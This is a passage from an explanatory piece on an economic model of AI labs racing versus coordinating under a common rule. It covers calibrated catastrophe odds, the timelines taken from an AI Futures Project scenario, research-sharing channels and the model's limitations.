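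In the calibration, racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under a common rule take 69 months and face a 6% chance. Gan took the racing figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and used them as inputs, so they aren't evidence that AI is this dangerous. Delay also helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. If it made none, a longer period would only prolong exposure to the risk, and labs wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or under a common rule.

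Gan mostly describes labs sharing research findings, so the training recipe is the channel closest to the model. The model doesn't treat downloaded weights, distillation or published scores separately. It also assumes that the labs are identical, so it can't show what happens when one is short of chips or experience. Real releases are also far from the ideal. With the calibrated value of κ, a lab that publishes its findings three months late improves its odds against each rival by about 25%. A lab that publishes only its weights keeps many of its findings to itself. Gan notes that published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.
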